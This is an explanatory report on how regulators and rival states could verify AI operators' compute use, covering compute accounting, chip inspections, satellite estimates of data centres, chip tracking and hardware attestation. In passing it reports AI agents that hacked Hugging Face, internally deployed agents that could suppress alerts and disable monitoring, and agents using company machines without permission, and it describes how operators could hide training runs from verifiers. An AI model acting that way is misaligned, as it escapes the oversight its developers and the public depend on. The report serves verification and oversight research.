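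IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases to the state, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. No court has tested the complaint. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and it may be right. A company that searches thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so OpenAI's long list does not show that its models behave worse than its competitors'.

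OpenAI's own count may also be too low. Reuters reports that the company is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, which it expects to take months. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the breach had stopped, but OpenAI later found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July. An operator that can overlook a running model for six days during an emergency could also leave one out of an honest declaration in a normal month.

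The monitoring itself can fail. According to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If that happens, the company's records may omit the events a verifier most wants to know about, even if every employee is honest.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident independently. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review could test OpenAI's account of that week, but it was not a search for other incidents, and the May and June warnings fell outside its dates.

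Statisticians can estimate how many incidents two searches have both missed. Suppose victims independently find 10 incidents, the company's review finds 80, and 8 appear on both lists. The company has found 8 of the victims' 10, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all incidents, the total would be about 100. The two lists together contain 82, so about 18 would remain undiscovered.

The method works only if the searches are independent and every incident is equally easy to find, and neither condition held in 2026. Victims often searched because the company had notified them or because they had read about other cases, and a dramatic breach is more likely than a quiet one to appear on both lists. Both problems increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. Even if both conditions held, the estimate would cover only incidents that victims could have detected, not those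 that happened entirely inside the company.

Most internal deployment involves no incident. A model that helps staff design its successor may follow every instruction and never contact an outside system, so no outside organization would have logs of its activity. A regulator may still need to know that the model exists, how many copies are running and what they are doing, whether or not current law requires the company to report it.

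## What a verifier has to establish: accurate, compliant and complete declarations

A regulator that wants to know about a company's internal models will normally start by requiring a declaration. It then has to check that the declared work happened as described (accuracy), that the rules allowed it (compliance) and that the operator left out nothing significant (completeness).

Baker and colleagues adapted this division from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Baker and colleagues added compliance because an accurate declaration can describe forbidden work. For instance, an operator might declare a deployment that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody noticed. They also distinguished declarations that omit work on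 known machines from those that omit the machines themselves.

Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips declares that 9,000 of them ran a customer chatbot throughout March. The verifier reruns a sample of the chatbot's work and gets the same answers, so the declaration is accurate. The chatbot has passed every required safety test, so it is compliant. But the declaration is incomplete, because it omits the other 1,000 chips, which the operator used for a forbidden training run. Checking the chatbot more thoroughly would never reveal that run.

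Some rules can be enforced without complete declarations. A verifier needs only accurate declarations to enforce a rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and only a reliable count of chips to enforce a cap on how many a company may own. A limit on training runs is harder to enforce because the operator has to show that it did not carry out a run that breaks the limit.

An operator hiding a violation will target the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues argue that the chance of detecting a deliberate violation is roughly the chance that this check detects it, however good the others are. An operator could also combine several small violations that each fall below the limit, so they suggest stricter limits for each check.

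Technical proposals often cover only part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre to show that the operator ran no undeclared work there. It does not address whether the declared work was allowed or whether the operator has chips elsewhere.

### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting turns completeness into arithmetic. Baker and colleagues take it further than Heim and colleagues' estimates for cloud customers by comparing the total with the declared uses. In outline, the verifier has to:

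1. Count the chips at every known site.
2. Multiply the count by the chips' peak speed and the length of the period, which gives the most computation they could have done.
3. Check the declared work and calculate how much computation it needed.
4. Subtract the verified work from the capacity.
5. Ask whether the remainder, added to the remainders from earlier periods, could hold a forbidden training run.

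*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates the amount of computation by multiplying the number of accelerators by their peak FLOP per second, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and the number of seconds they were active. A cloud provider would do this calculation for each customer from its own logs. In a closed stack, where one company controls the chips, the cloud and the deployment, the company being checked would supply all four numbers.

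Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second have a combined capacity of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the verified work accounts for 99 per cent of that capacity, the remaining 1 per cent, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 116 days. That total falls between the training compute of two older models, which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Google's PaLM.

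The table shows how long an unexplained 1 per cent would take to reach three possible limits, with the chips at peak speed.

| Chips in the fleet | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

The same percentage error matters more in a larger fleet. Under a 10²⁶ limit, a 1 per cent gap is harmless for an operator with 10,000 chips, but with a million chips it could hide a run of that size in 116 days. The times in the table assume peak speed, which real training doesn't reach. At 40 per cent of peak, they would be two and a half times as long, and the 116 days would become about 290.

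The verifier also has to carry unexplained compute forward from one account to the next. In a 30-day account, the 10,000-chip operator's unexplained 1 per cent is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well under a limit of 10²⁴, but the total over four such months exceeds that limit.

### Why the sum rarely closes

Reducing the unexplained share to 1 per cent is much harder than it looks in the example. An honest operator whose chips train at 40 per cent of peak leaves 60 per cent of their theoretical capacity unexplained. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

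One of their solutions is to count chip-hours instead. The verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken an efficient operator:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × achievable utilisation)

The result depends heavily on the last term. Suppose the operator says that all 10,000 chips were busy with declared training, which ran at 35 per cent of peak. If a skilled team could have reached 40 per cent, the same work needed only 8,750 chips. The other 1,250, an eighth of the fleet, could have trained something else and passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days.

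If the verifier assumes high efficiency, cheating becomes harder, but an honest company with mediocre engineers will be unable to explain all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar operators have achieved, and helping less efficient operators improve. But helping a rival train models faster would probably be unpopular with the verifier's own government.

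The verifier could instead estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than retrieving the stored result, so the hardware may do more operations than the declared work requires. The verifier would need to know how much repetition is normal. It could also check whether each chip's power use over time matches its declared job.

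The last step, showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, is also difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying what chips are doing.

A successful account can rule out a large hidden training run, but it could miss the use of a finished model, which takes far fewer chips. The 100 chips that make up 1 per cent of the example fleet might be enough to run an undeclared internal model for a small group of staff all year. That is below the scale that Baker and colleagues aim to verify.

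### Shavit's inspections

Shavit's 2023 scheme tries to find at least one chip that took part in a forbidden run. It has three parts:

- At random times, firmware on each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a commitment to them, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it.
- The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. It must show which transcript produced the weights saved on any inspected chip.
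- Governments track chips from the factory and keep a directory of their owners, so that the operator can't hide a stockpile.

Inspectors choose chips from the directory at random, then check each one's serial number, read its saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. If a forbidden run uses a share *q* of the chips and inspectors examine *s* chips, the chance that they miss the run is (1 − *q*)ˢ. For a run on 100 of 10,000 chips, they would need to examine about 230 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 100.

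Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part in the run but saved nothing during the inspection window. With one copy saved every ten days on average and a 30-day window, this raises the number to about 240, spread over the 116 days of the example run. Weights saved before the run passed the limit don't prove that it did, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises this detection rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier that wants to catch a run earlier can set its own trigger lower.

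The inspections could be practical for very large training runs. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

When Shavit proposed the scheme, there was no proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a fabricated one, and many chips lacked the security features it needs. Researchers also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt some chips until verifiers can reliably recognise training. His guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator allowed the verifier to monitor. A forbidden run could take place on the exempt chips, so the verifier could not establish that the operator's declarations were complete.

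### Six layers and a receipt for every job

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" for verifying a declaration. Each layer is a group of related methods that, if fully developed, could check accuracy, compliance and completeness by itself.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Current features are probably not secure enough |
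| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Researchers still have to develop the analysis |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, combined with re-run samples of work | Margins of error could hide small jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers that conflict with the declaration | Staff may lie successfully |
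| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers are meant to back each other up, so that an operator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, calls the layers "largely independent". They are less independent in a closed stack, because the operator designs the chips' security features and there are fewer outside suppliers whose employees might report something. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also draw on many of the same people, so a company that confines a project to a small, loyal team weakens both.

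The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined operator. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until substantial research has been done.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines compute accounting with hardware that would do much of the checking. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and issue a signed receipt for every piece of work. For example, receipts from three chips might show how much computation each contributed to a model. The processors could add up these amounts and report only that the total was below a limit, keeping the details private.

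To prove that it had not trained a model above the limit, the operator would combine the receipts for all its work. The receipts would have to show that no job contributed to such a run and that the jobs added up to the full capacity of the data centre. The processors could also certify that a chip had been idle, so an honest operator could account for unused capacity.

This would solve much of the utilisation problem, because the verifier would no longer need to guess how efficiently the chips had worked. But Petrie and colleagues describe their mechanisms as rough sketches. An operator might still bring in the results of undeclared computation by disguising them as ordinary training data, though Petrie and colleagues think researchers can probably solve this problem. They also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections and a register of each device's owner and location.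 In a closed stack, a verifier could put little trust in the guarantee if the operator also made the second processor.

### Operators that can't afford to be caught

A verifier may not need to catch every violation. Shavit assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", which would benefit from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Partial checks can deter such an operator if the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from the violation. If a forbidden model is worth $1 billion and the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the penalty must be more than $5 billion.

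A long training run gives the verifier many opportunities to find it. If each day's result were independent, a daily check with a 2 per cent chance of success would have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run within 116 days. In practice, a disguise that works one day will probably work the next, so the chance of finding the run is probably lower.

Some evidence suggests that training is hard to disguise for long. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in simulated data centres, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the paper's method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. At that detection rate, the penalty needs to be only about 15 per cent larger than the gain to deter cheating.

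Even certain detection will not deter an operator that expects no penalty. Petrie and colleagues mention terrorists indifferent to punishment and powerful states able to resist it. A company could be similarly undeterred if its government depended on its products, or if its leaders believed that a new model would put them too far ahead for a later fine to matter. The verifier would then have to find the run early enough for someone to stop it, or rely on chips that block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues' second processor could do this, but whoever set its rules would have great power over everyone using the chips.

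Deterrence also works only on people who are deciding whether to cheat. OpenAI overlooked a running model for six days in July 2026, so a declaration for that week would have been incomplete even though no one intended to deceive. Large penalties might make a company search more carefully, but they would not deter an AI agent that used the company's machines without permission.

### Faults and false alarms

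Chips fail, sensors drift and log entries go missing, so a discrepancy is not always a violation. Kimpson and colleagues' 87 per cent detection rate came with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Suppose both rates applied to a day's monitoring of one site, and hidden training took place on one day in every 1,000. In a million days of monitoring across many sites, the verifier would catch 870 of the 1,000 days with hidden training. It would also get 999 false alarms on the 999,000 days without it, so more than half of all alarms would be false.

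A guilty operator could then blame a fault and have a good chance of being believed. If the verifier punished only a quarter of the violations it detected, the chance of punishment would fall from 87 per cent to about 22 per cent. The penalty would then have to be more than four and a half times the gain to deter the operator.

Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site or staff concerned, then demanding more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could require the operator to switch off the chips during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many small ones that each have an excuse. Such penalties would sometimes fall on an honest operator with a broken sensor. Testing the equipment beforehand would help,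 because the verifier would know how many faults to expect and could investigate an operator that had far more.

Some faults produce no alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor to recognise permitted work from recordings of the current that chips draw. If the operator was secretly training a model during those recordings, the monitor could treat hidden training as normal. A verifier therefore needs evidence that its equipment is working before it can be reassured by a month without alarms.

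### A customer, a regulator and a rival state

A customer who pays for a particular model mainly needs to know that this model answered its requests. The most likely deception is that the operator used a cheaper one. The customer may be willing to trust the chip vendor or a commercial auditor, and can claim a refund or leave if the operator cheats. The customer does not need to know what the operator's other chips are doing.

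A domestic regulator that enforces a limit on training must establish that a company's declarations are accurate, compliant and complete. The company may hide records and mislead inspectors, but the regulator can require it to keep records, impose civil and criminal penalties, protect employees who report violations, and choose who supplies the meters. Partial checks may therefore be enough if the regulator is willing to use its powers and has at least one measurement the company doesn't control.

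A rival state has to assume that the other government may be helping the operator, or may be the operator itself. That government could make several companies contribute chips to one secret training run, so that each company's share was too small to find easily. Shavit proposes treating all the companies as one large operator, which requires many more inspections. A government also has the experts and the unlimited physical access needed to defeat a chip's security features, and it can punish employees who talk. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant staff make regular visits of equal length to a building secured by the verifier, so that those who talk do not stand out.

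The monitored country also has reason to distrust a foreign sensor, which might be a spying device. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the sensors' designs and take apart a random sample. The two sides would analyse sensitive data on small computing clusters that the verifier supplies and guards, while the monitored country controls what information leaves.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for missing technology. A regulator can get that access through domestic law, but a rival state, which has more reason to distrust the operator, has to negotiate for it. The rival state also has to work out for itself how many chips the other country has, because a data centre missing from the original count would not appear in the remainder.

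## Finding and measuring data centres from outside

A verifier needs to know where an operator's chips are and roughly how many there are before it can find out what they did. It can learn much of this without the operator's consent, because the largest AI data centres can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego and have to release nearly all of it outdoors as heat. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public database of such sites.

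### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure a site. They usually hear of it first from news reports or company announcements, then look for it in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In one case, they had read only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

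Permits contain details that images don't show. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size, often with blueprints and the owner's name. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though less reliably at the largest sites.

The main calculation starts with the cooling equipment. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

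IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Using the model, they estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

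Most estimates are less exact. The model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch had for comparison, but Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data, so the comparison somewhat overstates its accuracy. Epoch expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

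### The evidence for Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows SpaceX's newer Memphis data centre from the first land clearing in February 2025. By September, images showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. In October the gas turbines that supply the site looked connected, and Epoch concluded that the first group of chips was running.

SpaceX's prospectus later described that group as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using roughly 210 megawatts, close to the estimate based on the chillers. It also listed a second group of 110,000 processors using 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more using over 400, for a total of at least 440,000 processors and 830 megawatts. Epoch interprets these megawatts as the power of the servers alone, so it adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 946 megawatts. Epoch adopted this estimate in the summer of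 2026, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still used it in November, when Colossus 2 ranked second to a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

The best-known outside estimate of Colossus 2 therefore rests largely on the operator's own numbers. The images provide a check on those numbers, since Epoch calculates from them that the cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. A prospectus is also more trustworthy than a press release, because investors can sue over false statements in it. For a military site with no prospectus, a verifier would have only the estimates from images.

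SpaceX also reported 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, which is harder to reconcile with outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the older Memphis site at 340 megawatts, bringing the total for the two sites to about 1.29 gigawatts. SpaceX may have installed more chips since Epoch's June images, may have others elsewhere, or may count capacity differently, but the images aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

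### From megawatts to FLOP per month

The table converts the power of Colossus 2 into an amount of computation. The 2.15 kilowatts per chip comes from the prospectus figures plus Epoch's 14 per cent, and the 40 per cent utilisation is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Result | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | Epoch's estimate | 946 megawatts | 676 to 1,324 megawatts |
| Number of chips | 2.15 kilowatts each, including a share of the other equipment | 440,000 | Large if the chip type is unknown |
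| Peak speed | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, using 8-bit numbers | 2.2 × 10²¹ per second | Half as fast with 16-bit numbers |
| Actual speed | 40 per cent of peak | 8.8 × 10²⁰ per second | A quarter lower or higher, for 30 to 50 per cent |
| One month | 30 days without a break | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Lower if chips stand idle |

Epoch uses the 8-bit speed because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs now use that format. If all the uncertainties quantified in the table pushed in the same direction, the monthly total could be as low as 6 × 10²⁶ or as high as 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

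That range assumes the verifier knows which chips are inside. Epoch expresses a data centre's computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s that would match its peak speed. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1,180 H100s per megawatt. The figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* give about 840 for that site, and those in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* give about 480 for Huawei's Horinger site in China. A verifier who knew only the megawatts could therefore be wrong by a further factor of two or more.

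This step is weakest for companies that design their own chips. When Epoch doesn't know what a building contains, it infers the chip type from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. It lists four types of TPU at Omaha, and projects that by late 2028 the site will have 4.5 times the computing capacity on 1.7 times the power. Most of that growth would come from better chips, which satellite images don't show.

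The rough total is precise enough for some purposes. At the lowest monthly figure, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five days, so a verifier enforcing that limit knows to monitor the site closely. But compute accounting, which compares verified work with total capacity, needs much greater precision. If an operator declared 440,000 chips but had 600,000, an estimate with Epoch's usual error might not reveal the difference.

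### The gas turbines in Memphis

Images taken from outside a large AI site have already contradicted one account of what was running there. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, began building Colossus 1 in 2024, and residents soon noticed gas turbines at the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups opposed to the turbines, asked the county for the permits in August. The county had none, according to the center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Someone counting turbines from permits alone would have found none in 2024 and 15 the following spring.

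The Southern Environmental Law Center then arranged a flight over the site. Its press release of 9 April 2025, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, reported 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him it was running only 15 of them. Days later, a thermal camera on a second flight showed 33 of the 35 giving off significant heat, according to the centre's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*.

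If the turbines were of average size, the 18 missing from the mayor's figure had a capacity of about 217 megawatts. At full load, they could have powered roughly 100,000 H100s, but the heat shows only that they were running, not at what load.

xAI's side defended the turbines and did not deny that they were there. In a webinar that Willison quotes, a speaker named Lynn argued that temporary sources of pollution need no permit for up to 364 days a year. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's main business group, announced in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that the site now had 150 megawatts from the grid, and that about half the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready in the autumn.

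The law centre was campaigning against xAI and later helped to sue it, so it had an interest in a high count. But others can check a count of turbines in a photograph, and images have since supported xAI too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found 12 turbines in an image from October 2025, when xAI had permission for 15.

A similar dispute followed at Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line, where xAI generates power for Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how reporters flew a thermal drone over the plant in January 2026 and found 15 turbines running without permits. xAI did not respond to the reporters. The state regulator agreed that the turbines were operating but considered them portable and therefore exempt, so the remaining dispute was whether the law required permits for them.

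Operators can also overstate what they have. The Federation of American Scientists' study compares satellite images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork seems to have been nearing completion only in August, though Khazna may have been referring to something else.

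### Capacity, not purpose

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models. An image from 15 June in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows some new solar panels but no major change since February. Epoch knew about the site's new user from the agreement, not from the image.

Satellite images, permits and power estimates can reveal a site and give an upper limit on how much computing it could do. They do not show which model is running, whether the chips are training it or serving customers, or for what purpose. Epoch's figures describe the power a site could draw, not what it draws on a given day. A thermal image can show that equipment was running, but only at the moment the image was taken. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring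 a finished site, where little changes on the outside.

### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply is easier to watch. Several small sites can also train a model together, and a verifier who looked only for large buildings could miss them.

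Tracking chips starts with counting them at the factory or during an inspection. Inspectors can then install cameras to check that the chips don't leave the building. Less intrusively, servers at known locations can send each chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

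A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. This holds only while the chip's secret key stays inside it, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of tracking, but only for chips that leave the country. The original bill, Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A later text from the House Rules Committee (2026) allowed a year and called for a mechanism that could reliably verify whether a chip had been illegally diverted. By November, the Senate had included the measure in its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,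 chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed then agreed to keep the measure in the final version of the defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

Eastland reports that Nvidia will now make some foreign customers run a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can show US auditors where the chips are. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Chip companies had previously argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

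Neither measure would do much about a closed stack in the United States, because Google can install its TPUs in its American data centres without exporting or selling them. If it sent them to one of its sites abroad, the new law might apply, but Google would be reporting the location of chips it also uses. With Nvidia's chips, the vendor and the operator are at least different companies.

A company that keeps the chips it designs has no chip sales to count, but a verifier can estimate how many it has from what its suppliers delivered. A foundry makes the silicon, a packaging company joins it to fast memory, and another company usually makes that memory. In an invented example, a foundry processes 10,000 silicon wafers for an operator, each wafer yields 60 working pieces, and each chip uses two pieces, so the operator should have 300,000 chips. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and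 the memory supplier delivered 2.8 million stacks, there could be 350,000 chips. The verifier would then have to ask whether spare parts, faulty chips or a second foundry explain the difference.

This count is better evidence than the operator's own inventory because two other companies hold the records. But those companies may not want to upset a large customer, and many such companies are in Taiwan or South Korea, where an American regulator can't simply demand documents. The count also doesn't show where the chips went. For Chinese chips, a foreign verifier may have no access to the factories. Huawei designs the Ascend chips used at its Horinger site, and Epoch's estimate of how many chips of the main type are there fell from 118,000 to 104,700 in a single revision in November 2026.

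### Sites that are hard to find or measure

Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, but the share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably not secret, since Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites and most of those it tracks are in the United States. But a verifier could not treat the database as a complete list. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods.

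Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power, so there is no electricity bill to check. More sites may go without utility power, since developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid supply, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). On-site generating equipment is easy to see, and Epoch used the turbines at Colossus 2 to check its estimate for the site. But turbines show only how much power a site could use, whereas a utility's meter records how much it did use. Permits may not provide the missing information either. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes nearly 500 megawatts of turbines that ran without them.

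Small sites are a greater problem. Epoch looks mainly for data centres that will reach about 100 megawatts. A site with 5,000 chips like those at Colossus 2 would need only about 11 megawatts, yet at 40 per cent of peak speed it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 116 days. Twenty such sites working together might do it in a week or two, depending on how much the distance between them slowed the work. Amazon's standard buildings also have no visible fans, and Epoch says that one can hold tens of thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore concludes that a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The verifier would probably depend more on chip records than on images to find them.

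A data centre in orbit would have no building permit or grid connection. The largest sites in Epoch's November ranking are all on the ground, so this is a problem for later. Solar panels in orbit produce about 0.4 kilowatts per square metre if they convert 30 per cent of the sunlight. Matching Colossus 2's power would take about 2.3 square kilometres of panels, and the 5,000-chip site would need about 27,000 square metres (roughly four football pitches). Governments and amateur astronomers already track satellites, so they would probably notice that much hardware and could estimate its power from the size of the panels. But inspectors would have no practical way to visit it and count the chips.

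## Hardware attestation when the operator also makes the chip

Many recent processors can produce an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software loaded on them. The confidential computing that some cloud companies sell relies on this technology. A verifier could use the same reports to check whether a machine had loaded the model and safeguards that the operator declared, which counting chips does not show. But each report depends on a secret key inside the chip, and in a closed stack the operator whose declaration is being checked also made the chip and installed the key.

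### From power-on to a signed report

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a chip that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to read or alter. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside them. As Gloria Z explains, the processor commonly encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still manages the virtual machine's memory but can read it only in encrypted form.

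Attestation turns the fingerprints from a measured boot into evidence that a verifier can check:

1. Before each stage runs, the machine updates its protected register using hashes, which are short numbers calculated from the software: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).
2. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts that number in a report, together with the register's value and the version of its own firmware. An old report would contain the wrong number.
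3. The chip signs the report with its secret key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to a root certificate that belongs to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier compares the reported value with the one that the approved software should produce.

The chip's key, the hardware that protects it and the manufacturer's certificate make up the root of trust. Every later check relies on these being sound and can't detect a fault in them.

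A valid report shows which software started on a genuine chip. Someone still has to examine that software to find out whether it does what the operator claims. Large AI models complicate attestation because they run on accelerators with their own memory. Nvidia's H100 has its own key and produces its own report, which the virtual machine can attach to the processor's report. The processor and the accelerator can also encrypt the data passing between them.

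### One request to Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models for phone features that need more computing power than a phone has. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that a user's data is hidden from everyone else, "including Google". Google runs the service on its own TPUs, so the service shows what attestation can do in a nearly closed stack. Google paid the security consultancy NCC Group to review the service. The published summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes the path of a request in detail.

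Suppose a phone asks the service to summarise a long conversation. The phone first obtains an anonymous token, which shows that it is a genuine device without identifying it. It then sends the request through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's network address from Google's servers. The request travels encrypted to a front-end server. The phone already has that server's public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses the private key on the server's behalf only if the server presents an authorisation from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime grants the authorisation after checking an attestation from the server.

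The front-end server passes the request to another server, which chooses the TPU machines that will run the model. All these machines identify one another with authorisations from Borg Prime. A filter checks the answer against Google's policies before it goes back to the phone.

The intermediate servers that handle the request run inside TEEs on AMD processors. For the TPUs, Google uses its own hardened design, which it describes as comparable to a typical TEE. AMD's certificates therefore give part of the system a root of trust outside Google. But Borg Prime checks the AMD reports against Google's internal reference values. The phone relies on a key that Google holds and on Google's promise about when Keystore will use it.

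Anderson and colleagues reported eleven findings and rated none above medium risk. They concluded that users have strong protection against a rogue employee, even one with deep access to many servers. User data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to expose it. They consider that power unavoidable, because a chip has to process the data in readable form and Google designs the chip. In theory, Google could compute on encrypted data or split each request among several companies that would all have to collude to read it. Researchers can do this for simple tasks, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

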